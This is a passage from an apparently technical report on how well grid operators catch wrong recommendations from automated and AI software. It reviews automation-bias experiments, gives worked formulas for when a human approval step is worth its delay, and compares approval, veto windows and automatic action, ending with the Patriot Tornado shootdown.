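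A utility that logs which displays its operators open would therefore have classed those 11 people as careful. It can use such a log to identify operators who did not check, but not to confirm that the others did. The time an operator spends on each display is a little more informative, and asking her for feeder B's load after she has answered would be more informative still.

Discounting was rare here, but it may be more common on the grid, where the evidence against a wrong plan can be less clear. Operators know that sensors freeze and measurements arrive late, so they have good reason to doubt a reading that disagrees with the software.

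### Advice about the fault and advice about the action

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two decision aids with pilots in simulated icing. One aid told the pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also told them how to respond. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was accurate. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. In many of the errors, pilots followed the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it did not fit.

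Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military task where people decided which unit should engage which target. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes the three aids that recommended decisions. One ranked every possible pairing, one showed the best three, and one recommended a single pairing. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single pairing. But that aid also made some of the underlying data harder to reach, which may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

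Manzey and colleagues found no such difference between their three aids. One possible reason is that the repair in their simulation followed directly from the diagnosis, so anyone who accepted that a particular valve was blocked had little left to decide. But on feeder A, the software can locate the fault correctly and still recommend a bad action, because the right action also depends on how much load feeder B can take.

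The results on this question are mixed, but they give some support to tools like GridOptions that present several strategies. An approval prompt has to recommend one action, which is the riskier kind of advice in the studies by Sarter and Schroeder and by Rovira and colleagues. Designers can at least avoid the second problem in Rovira's experiment by keeping the data behind the recommendation visible.

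### What a deadline does

Rice and Keller (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that people were more likely to go along with an automated aid when they had less time. Participants used the aid to search for targets in a simulated drone mission, and Rice and Keller varied both the aid's reliability and the time allowed. Going along with the aid more often improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, and made it worse when the aid was unreliable.

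Time pressure improved performance because people with plenty of time had often ignored a good aid and scored lower than the aid would have alone. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), found that pressure helped less when targets were easy to find.

Two later experiments on luggage screening found no benefit from time pressure. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter time reduced performance both with and without an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter time reduced performance only for those without an aid. But people using an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, even when its advice came after their inspection.

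The experiments gave conflicting results on whether time pressure can improve overall performance. The tasks differed, and people may also have differed in how willing they were to rely on the aid when they had time. But overall performance is the wrong measure for an approval step, because it can improve while the approver catches fewer errors.

Suppose the software proposes 1,010 plans, of which ten are wrong. An operator with enough time rejects eight of the wrong plans and 50 of the right ones, making 52 mistakes in all. Under time pressure, she agrees more readily and rejects only three of the wrong plans and ten of the right ones, making 17 mistakes. Judged by total mistakes, the usual measure of performance, she does much better under pressure, but the number of wrong plans that reach the grid rises from two to seven. These figures are invented, but the effect will appear whenever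 pressure makes people agree more often and the software is usually right.

Olson and Sarter's experiment is more relevant because it measured whether pilots noticed the conflict, and they were worse at this under pressure. How much worse a grid operator would do depends on how much time she has and how long the check takes. Nine seconds may be generous for an X-ray image, but two minutes is short for a switching plan that requires a telephone call. Designers should therefore measure the detection rate under the deadline operators will face on the grid, since a rate measured without a deadline is likely to be too high.

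### Rejecting correct advice

An operator who rejected every proposal would have a detection rate of 100% but would make the software useless. Evaluators therefore also need to measure the share of correct recommendations that the approver rejects. Rejecting a correct recommendation can be as harmful as approving a wrong one. If an operator refuses a correct proposal to connect a reactor, the wind farm disconnects just as it would have without the software.

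In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public made an identification themselves, then saw advice from an AI system and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Answering first probably contributed to these results, because people who have committed to an answer have a reason to keep it. An approver who sees the software's plan before forming her own has no answer to defend, so the low rates of following wrong advice may not apply to her.

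Researchers recorded how air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, and later showed them their own solutions as if a machine had proposed them. The controllers rejected some of them. They may have distrusted the machine, but people also vary from day to day, and a controller may reasonably prefer a different solution the second time. Grid operators can likewise choose between several good remedies for an overloaded line. Before a utility counts a rejection as a mistake, it should check whether the operator's own remedy worked and arrived in time.

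If operators often reject good plans, managers may press them to approve more, or set up the software to require a written reason for each rejection. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Operators who can approve with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject may likewise let more wrong recommendations through.

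### One grid engineer and a machine-learning adviser

The best-described test of AI advice for correcting dangerous conditions on a power grid had one participant. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports the test, which took place in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes the participant as a power-system research engineer with a doctorate, who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation.

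The tool, ACAT, uses a neural network to recommend actions when a calculation shows that the loss of one element would break the grid's limits. The engineer worked through seven such situations on a simulated grid of 118 substations, each once with ACAT's advice and once without it, and repeated three of them without it. He could ignore the advice and often did. He could also test a remedy in one copy of the simulator before applying it to another that represented the real grid.

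ACAT too often recommended disconnecting customers, which operators regard as a last resort, and the operator resolved every situation without doing so. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants, which are common remedies. It also identified places by number, while operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

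In four of the seven situations, he took longer with the advice than on his first attempt without it. In one, where the loss of a transformer would overload other equipment, he took 918 seconds with ACAT and 468 without, even though he had already solved the problem once. But his solution with the advice changed the grid about half as much, by the researchers' measure. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT helped him here even though he did not trust it. In five of the seven situations, he rated his trust in ACAT between 1.7 and 2.3 on average on a five-point scale, about a point lower than his trust in the written operating procedures.

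With ACAT available, the engineer found a plan that removed every violation in the trial copy of the simulator. In the copy that stood for the real grid, he left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that a single action would be enough, and violations remained. An approval prompt that executes exactly the plan the operator has tested would prevent this kind of error. If operators can edit a plan before approving it, the software should recalculate the edited plan's effects.

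*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports more results from tests of an AI recommender on the same model grid. A person working with the tool needed adjustments no larger than the person alone in 57% of scenarios, and smaller than the tool alone in 83%. These percentages probably rest on very few scenarios, since four out of seven is 57% and five out of six is 83%. The results suggest that a knowledgeable person can improve on such a tool's plans, but they measure the size of the adjustments, not the share of errors caught.

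In the ACAT study, an experienced engineer using an immature tool rejected much of its advice, including its advice to disconnect customers, which shows that people do not always drift into agreement. The study does not show what he would have done after a year with a tool that was right 99 times in 100. It also does not give a detection rate, because the researchers did not plant wrong recommendations or decide beforehand which of ACAT's proposals an operator should refuse.

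### Recent experiments with AI advice

TenneT's 2025 trial of GridOptions contained no poor recommendations, but Viebahn and colleagues propose testing whether operators can detect and deal with them. They also note that results might differ under a higher workload or in a more stressful situation. The three operators who rated their workload found it minimal, so the trial provides little evidence of how operators would perform during a storm.

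Studies in simulated chemical plants come somewhat closer to emergency conditions. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues studied 47 people handling faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. The recommendations improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers also saw signs that people might rely on them too much and lose some awareness of the situation. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in a similar simulation. One of the four groups of 23 had AI support in addition to better alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes despite a flood of alarms and a failure that could overheat the reactor.

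These scenarios tested people's response to failures in the plant, such as a stuck pressure control or a lost nitrogen supply. Comparing people with and without good advice shows how much the advice helps. To learn how often people catch bad advice, an experimenter also has to give them some.

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes a large experiment in which the university's researchers estimated how often people catch wrong recommendations in a hospital setting. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten patient cases and rated how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. The screen always showed vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases it also showed an AI prediction, notes on the relevant data, or both.

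Participants scored well by rating their concern high for patients in danger and low for the others. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, and the most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100%. These percentages cannot be converted into a detection rate, because participants gave ratings rather than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The more useful finding for a control room is that the notes beside the prediction hardly helped. People followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the notes did not support it. Putting the load on feeder B next to the approval button will save the operator time, but this experiment gives reason to doubt that it will make her notice an overload.

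### Detection rates and how far they carry over

The table brings together the results that bear most directly on an approval prompt. All the percentages come from the Berlin life-support simulation.

| Test | People | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to proposed actions in flight, 2001 | 30 airline pilots | Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure |
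| Diagnosis of a fault, two studies, 2008 | Participants in a laboratory | 79% in one study, 25% in the other |
| Diagnosis only, 2012 | 14 engineering students | 57% |
| Diagnosis and list of actions, 2012 | 14 engineering students | 50% |
| Repair after approval, first experiment, 2012 | 14 engineering students | 64% |
| Repair after approval, second experiment, no earlier failure seen | 44 engineering students | 80% |
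| Repair after approval, second experiment, one earlier failure seen | 44 engineering students | 95% |
| ACAT advice on a simulated grid, 2022 | 1 power-system engineer | Not measured |
| GridOptions at TenneT, 2025 | 8 senior operators | Not measured |

Trained grid operators might do better than the students because they know their network, answer for the result, and in many cases have seen software fail. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this expectation. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In the studies where experts did their own kind of work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

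Expertise probably raises the detection rate, but it would be unwise to assume that it solves the problem. The main evidence against that assumption is the pilots, who often missed the conflicts even though they were experts doing their own kind of work. Carelessness doesn't easily explain the engineering students' results either, because they had passed a test on the system and the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong.

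Operators probably catch a smaller share of wrong recommendations than the students did in the laboratory. The students saw a wrong diagnosis within hours, while an operator may go a year without seeing a wrong plan. The students' readings also clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis every time. A switching plan that breaks the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, may be consistent with all the live readings, so even an experienced operator is likely to miss the error unless she simulates the possible outages.

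A reasonable first assumption is that operators will catch between 50% and 80% of errors that are visible on displays they normally use, if they have enough time to look. This range is a judgement based on the figures for people who had not seen the aid fail. The true rate could be lower, as in the study where only 25% rejected the wrong diagnosis. Until a utility has tested its own operators with planted errors and realistic deadlines, it should check whether its approval step would still be worth having if they caught only 25% of errors.

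## Deciding whether an approval step is worth its delay

Whether catching 25% of wrong recommendations justifies the delay depends on how often the software is wrong, how much harm a wrong action does and how much harm the waiting does. A designer can combine these in a short calculation, illustrated below with invented figures for feeder A.

### The basic comparison

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong and d the detection rate. C is the loss from carrying out a wrong action, and L is the loss from delaying a right one while the operator answers. Approval saves C when the software is wrong and the operator notices, and it costs L when the software is right. The step is worth having when

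p × d × C > (1 − p) × L

Suppose 2,000 customers on the healthy sections of feeder A are waiting for power and approval takes five minutes, so L is 10,000 customer minutes. Suppose also that a wrong action adds 500,000 customer minutes of lost power, for example by cutting off 5,000 customers for 100 minutes. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, approval is worth its delay when d exceeds 0.9 × 10,000 / (0.1 × 500,000), or 18%.

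| Recommendations that are wrong | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | 198%, which is impossible |

As the software makes fewer errors, an operator therefore has to catch a larger share of them to justify the delay. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, an operator who used to justify the delay by catching one in five wrong plans has to catch nearly all of them. But if the attention model described earlier is right, she will check less because she sees fewer failures.

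The same formula gives the error rate above which approval is worth its delay. This threshold falls from 3.8% to 2.4% as the detection rate rises from 50% to 80%, the range suggested in the previous section. At a detection rate of 25%, it is 7.4%. Some published methods do not account for missed errors. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which helps decide which automated classifications a person should review, assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. It does so to study other parts of the problem, but on feeder A that assumption would justify approval at an error rate of just 2%.

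The answer also differs between actions. If only 100 customers are waiting, L falls to 500, and at an error rate of 2% the operator needs to catch 5% of wrong plans. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for checking documents that a machine has read, and concludes that one confidence threshold cannot suit every item when the consequences of an error differ. A utility could likewise require approval for only some of the switching actions its software proposes.

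C is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on whether AI saves time once its errors are counted, suggests reporting the loss at which the decision changes. For feeder A, this is (1 − p) × L / (p × d). With 2% of plans wrong and a detection rate of 76%, it comes to about 645,000 customer minutes, or 2,000 customers without power for almost five and a half hours. Engineers may find it easier to judge whether a wrong action would exceed that loss than to estimate C.

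### What a rejection costs

When the operator rejects a plan, customers stay without power until she finds another. The basic comparison leaves out this delay, which has no benefit if the rejected plan was right.

Let f be the share of right recommendations she rejects and R the extra loss each time she does so. W is the loss that remains after she correctly rejects a wrong one. The condition becomes

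p × d × (C − W) > (1 − p) × (L + f × R)

Suppose she needs 20 minutes to work out and carry out her own switching. R is then 40,000 customer minutes, and W is 50,000 because it includes the first five minutes. If she rejects 5% of right plans, the detection rate she needs at an error rate of 10% rises from 18% to 24%. At 2% it rises to 131%, so approval cannot pay however well she checks. (The formula ignores the five minutes customers lose before she approves a wrong plan. Including them would raise the 24% by less than two percentage points.)

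Leaving out f would make the most suspicious operator look like the best one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) avoids this by fixing the false-alarm rate before calculating how many errors a checker detects.

The loss that follows when an operator rejects a wrong plan matters most when the grid needs immediate action. If a line is overheating and the operator rejects the software's plan without having another, the line disconnects. The resulting loss may be as large as the one the wrong plan would have caused, in which case catching the error has no benefit. Before relying on approval for such an action, a designer should check that the operator will have a workable alternative and enough time to use it.

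### How long the operator should check

So far the checking time has been fixed, but an operator who takes longer should catch more. Suppose her detection rate after t minutes of checking is

d = 1 − e^(−t/2)

She catches 39% of wrong plans in one minute, 63% in two and 86% in four. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the last, while the 2,000 customers go on waiting at the same cost. The best time to stop is when the two are equal, which gives

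t = 2 × ln(p × C / (4,000 × (1 − p)))

The table compares this attentive operator with a complacent one whose detection rate is a quarter as high after the same checking time. The last column shows the average saving per recommendation compared with automatic action.

| Wrong plans | Operator | Best checking time | Detection rate | Saving in customer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Attentive | 5.3 minutes | 93% | 36,900 |
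| 10% | Complacent | 2.5 minutes | 18% | 4,400 |
| 2% | Attentive | 1.9 minutes | 61% | 2,400 |
| 2% | Complacent | None | 0% | 0 |

At an error rate of 2%, the attentive operator would catch 92% of wrong plans in five minutes, but she would need to catch 98% to justify the delay. A 1.9-minute check catches far fewer but is worth its delay. Even at the start of a check, the complacent operator saves only 1,250 customer minutes per minute of checking, while the delay loses 1,960. Unless the utility can improve her checking, it should remove the step.

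Removing the approval step would not make customers worse off than they were with the older software. With 2% of plans wrong and no approval, the average loss is 10,000 customer minutes per plan, compared with about 13,100 when 10% are wrong and an attentive operator makes the best possible check.

Lijo uses the same curve, which comes from Bernard Koopman's work in the 1940s on searching for hidden targets, and concludes that while checking is still worthwhile, better software makes the work faster but hardly any more accurate. This is because a sensible checker responds to better software by checking less. On feeder A, wrong plans that get past the attentive operator make up 0.7% of all plans when the software errs 10% of the time and 0.8% when it errs 2% of the time. If the software's error rate is below about 0.8%, she should not check at all.

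This depends on her knowing the true error rate. If she believes it is 1% when it is 10%, she will check for only 28 seconds under the formula and catch 21% of wrong plans instead of 93%. In Lijo's model, overestimating the software's reliability tenfold causes almost five times as much loss as underestimating it tenfold, provided some checking is worthwhile in both cases. The exact figures depend on the shape of the curve, but for any shape, people who trust the software too much check less and miss more. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI model that reviewed financial briefs. When told that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the true rate was 30%, the model let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The experiment does not directly show how people behave.

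A real operator's curve will be less smooth. Looking up the load on feeder B takes seconds and reveals one kind of error, while calling the field crew takes minutes and reveals another. Some errors will escape however long she looks, and *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) allows for this by adding a share of undetectable errors. On the grid, this share would include wrong plans that match every display the operator has. A utility would need simulator tests to find out how its own operators' detection rate grows with time.

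### Delays that catch nothing

The 1.9 minutes in the table include only checking time. While the operator finishes a telephone call or searches for the prompt, customers wait and she catches no errors. At an error rate of 2%, about 74 seconds of this delay cancels the entire saving of 2,400 customer minutes. The operator in the earlier storm example took 90 seconds just to notice the prompt. At an error rate of 10%, some of the saving would remain even after a delay of 20 minutes.

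A minute spent checking one switching plan also delays any other plans waiting for approval. If plans for two more feeders are waiting, each with 2,000 customers, that minute delays restoration for 6,000 customers instead of 2,000. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile then rises from 0.8% to about 2.4%. If the software errs 2% of the time, an attentive operator should therefore check the plan when one feeder is down but not when three are.

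Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that reviewers with a growing queue have good reason to check fewer items and spend less time on each. They point out that risky items often arrive when the queue is longest, so checking falls when more items need it. Storms may cause the same problem in a control room by damaging sensors and communications while approval prompts pile up. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, an operator who approves quickly in these conditions may not be complacent.

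### Adding a hard deadline

Customers on feeder A lose a little more with every minute, but other actions become useless at a certain moment. In the earlier wind farm example, where the operator has 35 seconds to approve connecting a reactor, she loses nothing by answering in 30 seconds and everything by answering in 40. For such an action, L is the share of late approvals multiplied by J, the loss when the right action comes too late:

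p × d × C > (1 − p) × (share of late approvals) × J

Suppose connecting the reactor when it is not needed would do as much harm as losing the wind farm (C = J). If 10% of answers are late and 10% of recommendations are wrong, the operator has to catch 90% of the wrong ones for the approval step to be worth its delay. If a colleague covers the telephone and only 1% of answers are late, catching 9% is enough. Very few operators could improve their detection rate enough to offset nine more late answers in every hundred.

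A deadline and a gradual loss can also occur together. Suppose backup power at a water-pumping station on feeder A lasts four minutes after the prompt appears. The attentive operator's best checking time at an error rate of 10% was 5.3 minutes, but the pumps will stop if she takes more than four. Stopping at four minutes reduces the average saving by only about 900 customer minutes, because she has already found most of the errors she would find. She should therefore aim to finish well before the deadline to leave a margin for slow answers.

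### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, published a related calculation for deciding who should detect a failure and respond to it. It uses the chance that a failure has really occurred, how often the human and the machine each miss one, how often each raises a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. Automation has the lower expected loss when

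(chance of a failure) × (human miss rate − machine miss rate) × (loss from a miss)

is greater than

(chance of no failure) × (machine false-alarm rate − human false-alarm rate) × (loss from a false alarm)

A designer can count a late response as a miss, since the formula has no separate term for delay. The method can also be used to compare ways of using automation. Suppose high voltage sometimes requires connecting a reactor, and the operator and the software make the mistakes shown in the table. With approval, the reactor connects only if the software recommends it and the operator agrees. The last row assumes that their mistakes are independent.

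| Who decides | Real emergencies missed | Unnecessary actions when there is no emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 20% | 1% |
| Software alone | 2% | 5% |
| Software with approval | 21.6% | 0.05% |

If a missed emergency costs 500,000 and an unnecessary action 10,000, approval has the lowest expected loss when fewer than about one case in 200 is a real emergency. When emergencies are more common than that, the software should act alone. Approval prevents nearly all unnecessary actions, but the operator also misses some emergencies that the software caught. It therefore suits situations where false alarms are common and missing an emergency does limited harm.

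In practice, the operator and the software are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they often rely on the same sensors. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic monitor and a human who share some errors. They found that the best alarm setting for the machine alone is not the best for the pair. A supplier who tunes software to be as accurate as possible on its own may therefore deliver the wrong setting for a control room that requires approval.

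### Authority in a rejected take-off

In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes a mathematical analysis, which he developed from 1997 onwards, of decisions made under time pressure. In his example, an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. The pilot should abort the take-off if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue and make an emergency landing. She has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse it, decide and start braking.

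In the model, the sensor can raise a false alert. The pilot can hesitate, or she can misread the situation because a burst tire or a bird strike can look like an engine failure. The losses from wrong and late decisions vary with the situation. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert when the pilot decides and when the computer decides.

The pilot should decide far below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

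A better display reduces the problem but may not solve it. The usual alert reads "Engine failure", and the pilot has to work out whether to stop or continue the take-off. In a 2000 paper, Inagaki concluded that conventional warnings do not reduce accidents from rejected take-offs, and showed that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display told them directly whether to stop or continue. In later experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

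On the grid, too, the right level of automation for an action can change within minutes. An operator might approve opening a busbar coupler when a line has eight minutes left before it overheats, but waiting for her approval would make little sense with 20 seconds left. The comparison with a pilot has limits, because a pilot chooses between two practised actions and knows the airspeed at which the right choice changes, while a grid operator may face an unfamiliar plan and an uncertain deadline.

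Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied similar reasoning to cars. When the car ahead brakes suddenly and the driver does not react, a computer can either warn the driver or brake automatically. Suppose it recognises 95% of such emergencies and, in 98% of those, correctly detects that the driver has not reacted. Automatic braking then prevents 93% of the accidents. If only 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time, a warning prevents 65%. But when the computer is wrong and the road is clear, the driver can ignore a warning, while automatic braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more data, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. The same trade-off arises when software waits for another set of measurements before proposing switching.

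Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated a nuclear plant's emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube, according to Inagaki's 2003 account. They compared approval, a veto window and automatic action, varying the reliability of both the operators and the automation. The veto window gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, and automatic action gave the lowest workload. But neither measure includes the harm from wrong actions, which approval is meant to prevent.

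### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas treat wrong recommendations as independent, but one wrong line rating in the software's data could spoil all 40 plans it proposes in an evening. If the operator has a 61% chance of catching each wrong plan and stops using the software after the first catch, she will let through less than one wrong plan on average, compared with the roughly 16 that the formulas predict. Approval is then worth much more than the formulas suggest. But if her own display uses the same wrong rating, she may approve all 40. A designer should list the data that the software and the operator share, and assume a detection rate near zero for errors in those data.

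The error rate is uncertain too, especially for new software. For a single decision with a fixed checking time, engineers can use the average, so if they think 1% and 9% are equally likely, they can use 5%. A utility needs stronger evidence to drop approval permanently. By Lijo's rule, the number of correct plans it needs to see in a row is about three divided by the error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile. For the attentive operator on feeder A, that means 376 correct plans, each independently checked. Plans from quiet days would not show how the software performs in a storm, and a software update could change the error rate.

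Rare disasters can account for most of C. Suppose 99 wrong actions in 100 each lead to 100,000 lost customer minutes, and the other starts a blackout that leads to 40 million. The average is 499,000, and four-fifths of it comes from an event the utility may never have seen. An analyst who relied on the utility's records alone would set C at 100,000 and conclude that, at an error rate of 10%, the operator has to catch 90% of wrong plans, rather than 18%, to justify the delay. The detection rate may also be lowest for the worst errors, such as a hidden breach of the N-1 rule. It is safer to calculate p × d × C separately for each kind of error and add up the results than to multiply three averages.

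The formulas also leave out accountability. A utility may want a named person to answer for each switching action even if her approval prevents little harm. But approval can make her responsible without giving her much influence over the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures a person's share in an outcome by how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's data, analysis and choice are known. Douer and Meyer applied this measure to automated weapons and found that the human share is often low even when the human has major functions.

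An operator who approved every plan would score zero on this measure, because anyone who knew the software's proposal would know what was going to happen. A signature is therefore weak evidence of control. The measure does not show whether an operator's contribution is useful, since one who rejected plans at random would score above zero. Inagaki and Sheridan add that it may be unwise to blame a person who had full authority but too little time to use it. A utility that keeps the approval step for accountability should therefore make sure the operator has the time and information to reject a plan.

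## Choosing between approval, veto, advance approval and automatic action

When an operator does not have enough time to judge a plan during a disturbance, a utility can keep people in charge in other ways. It can let the software act unless the operator objects, ask the operator to authorise the response before the event, or allow automatic action within limits that engineers have set. These options fail in different ways, and some failures stay hidden much longer than others.

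### Approval at the moment

Approval suits actions that can wait for the operator's slowest answers, such as restoring the N-1 margin or relieving an overload that leaves eight minutes to act. It fails when the operator answers late or approves a wrong plan. A utility can easily find late answers in its logs, but an unchecked approval looks the same there as a careful one and may cause no visible harm for months.

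A plan can also go out of date while it waits for approval. Suppose feeder B carries 280 amperes and has a limit of 400, and the software proposes using it to supply section 3, which draws 90. If feeder B's load rises to 320 before the operator answers, the switching would bring the total to 410, which is over the limit. The software should repeat its calculation just before it moves the switches, and withdraw the plan if it no longer works.

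### A veto window

With a veto window, the plan goes ahead if nobody answers. The window has to fit within the time left for approval, so in the wind farm example it could last at most 35 seconds.

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 actions, each with a hard deadline, and 20 of them are wrong. The operator misses the deadline on one prompt in ten. When she responds in time, she rejects 60% of the wrong actions and none of the right ones.

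| Arrangement | Right actions carried out in time | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 882 of 980 | About 7 of 20 |
| Veto window | 980 of 980 | About 9 of 20 |
| Automatic action | 980 of 980 | 20 of 20 |

The veto window results in 98 more right actions than approval and two more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong action does more than 49 times as much harm as missing a right one. It is also better than automatic action, because waiting does no harm as long as the action still meets the deadline.

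Waiting prolongs the outage when customers are already without power. A 60-second window on feeder A leaves 2,000 customers without power for an extra minute each time. If the operator approves the plan after 15 seconds, the delay is only 15 seconds. A button that carries out the plan immediately would remove the wait, but it would also make it easy to approve the plan without looking at it.

A veto window fails when the operator misses the announcement or finds the error too late. The log will look the same whether she checked the plan and agreed or never saw it, unless the software also records whether she opened the plan.

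### Checking during a countdown

The table assumes that operators check equally well under approval and veto, but one experiment suggests they might check more when the software is about to act on its own. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of the life-support simulation described above, with three levels of automation. At the lowest level, participants had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the middle level, the software diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. At the highest level, it also carried out the repair unless the participant vetoed it. The support failed completely in a tenth of the trials.

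Automation made diagnosis faster and more accurate. When it failed, people used to the middle level of automation slowed down more than people used to the highest. Records of what participants had looked at show that those at the highest level, who did not have to carry out repairs, spent more time cross-checking the software's diagnosis, which may explain the difference.

Manzey and colleagues give two reasons why this result is hard to interpret. The veto came with a fixed time interval, so the groups were under different time pressure, and participants improved strongly with practice. Lorenz and colleagues also describe the highest level as "subject to operator approval or veto", so it is not entirely clear what happened when a participant did nothing. When the software failed, it stopped helping instead of giving a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment does not show how often people would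 have vetoed a wrong repair.

The later experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests the opposite. Participants whose aid carried out the repair after they approved it often skipped the most laborious checks and had trouble returning to manual work when the aid failed. One possible explanation is that an approver can end the wait by answering, while a person facing a fixed countdown gains nothing by finishing early. If so, the benefit in the 2002 experiment came from the time set aside for checking, which a designer could also build into an approval step.

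### Stepping in too early or too late

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) studied a looser form of management by exception. Under a proposal called free flight, pilots would choose their own routes, and air traffic controllers would step in only when necessary. Dekker and Woods gathered four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a static radar picture and asked them to solve a problem under these rules. In the problem, one aircraft had lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after it began to climb, while rush-hour traffic approached on a crossing route.

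One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would overwhelm the controllers with messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft might bring them into conflict with those behind, whose pilots would still be choosing their own routes. A general warning would help little, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group agreed on none of these options and left the matter to the pilots.

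Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for air traffic controllers. Early on, controllers do not have enough evidence to justify restricting everyone. By the time they have it, they may have to take detailed control of a few aircraft with little time left. An alarm at a fixed threshold does not solve this, because designers usually set the threshold too early or too late. Dekker and Woods recommend that the automation continuously show how hard it is working to stay within limits, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before the automation runs out of options.

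Experience may not reduce delay much. After a close call, controllers tend to intervene earlier. But if an early intervention succeeds, they never learn whether it was necessary, and they may gradually go back to waiting.

The study can't show how often controllers would step in too late, since the group had no time limit. The dilemma between acting on early information and waiting too long also applies less to a veto window than to an automatic controller that runs continuously, because a veto window has a fixed decision time and presents one plan. But the operator still faces it when she needs an alternative to that plan. Suppose a line will overheat in eight minutes, and the software announces that it will open a busbar coupler in seven. If she vetoes the plan immediately, she is relying on the first measurements, but if she waits six minutes for better ones, it will be too late to use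 power plants that take six minutes to change their output.

The two studies are compatible, because people may check a single announced action carefully and still not know when to interrupt a running process.

### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system can work with either approval or a veto. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

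The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the aircraft descended, Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure in its equipment. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

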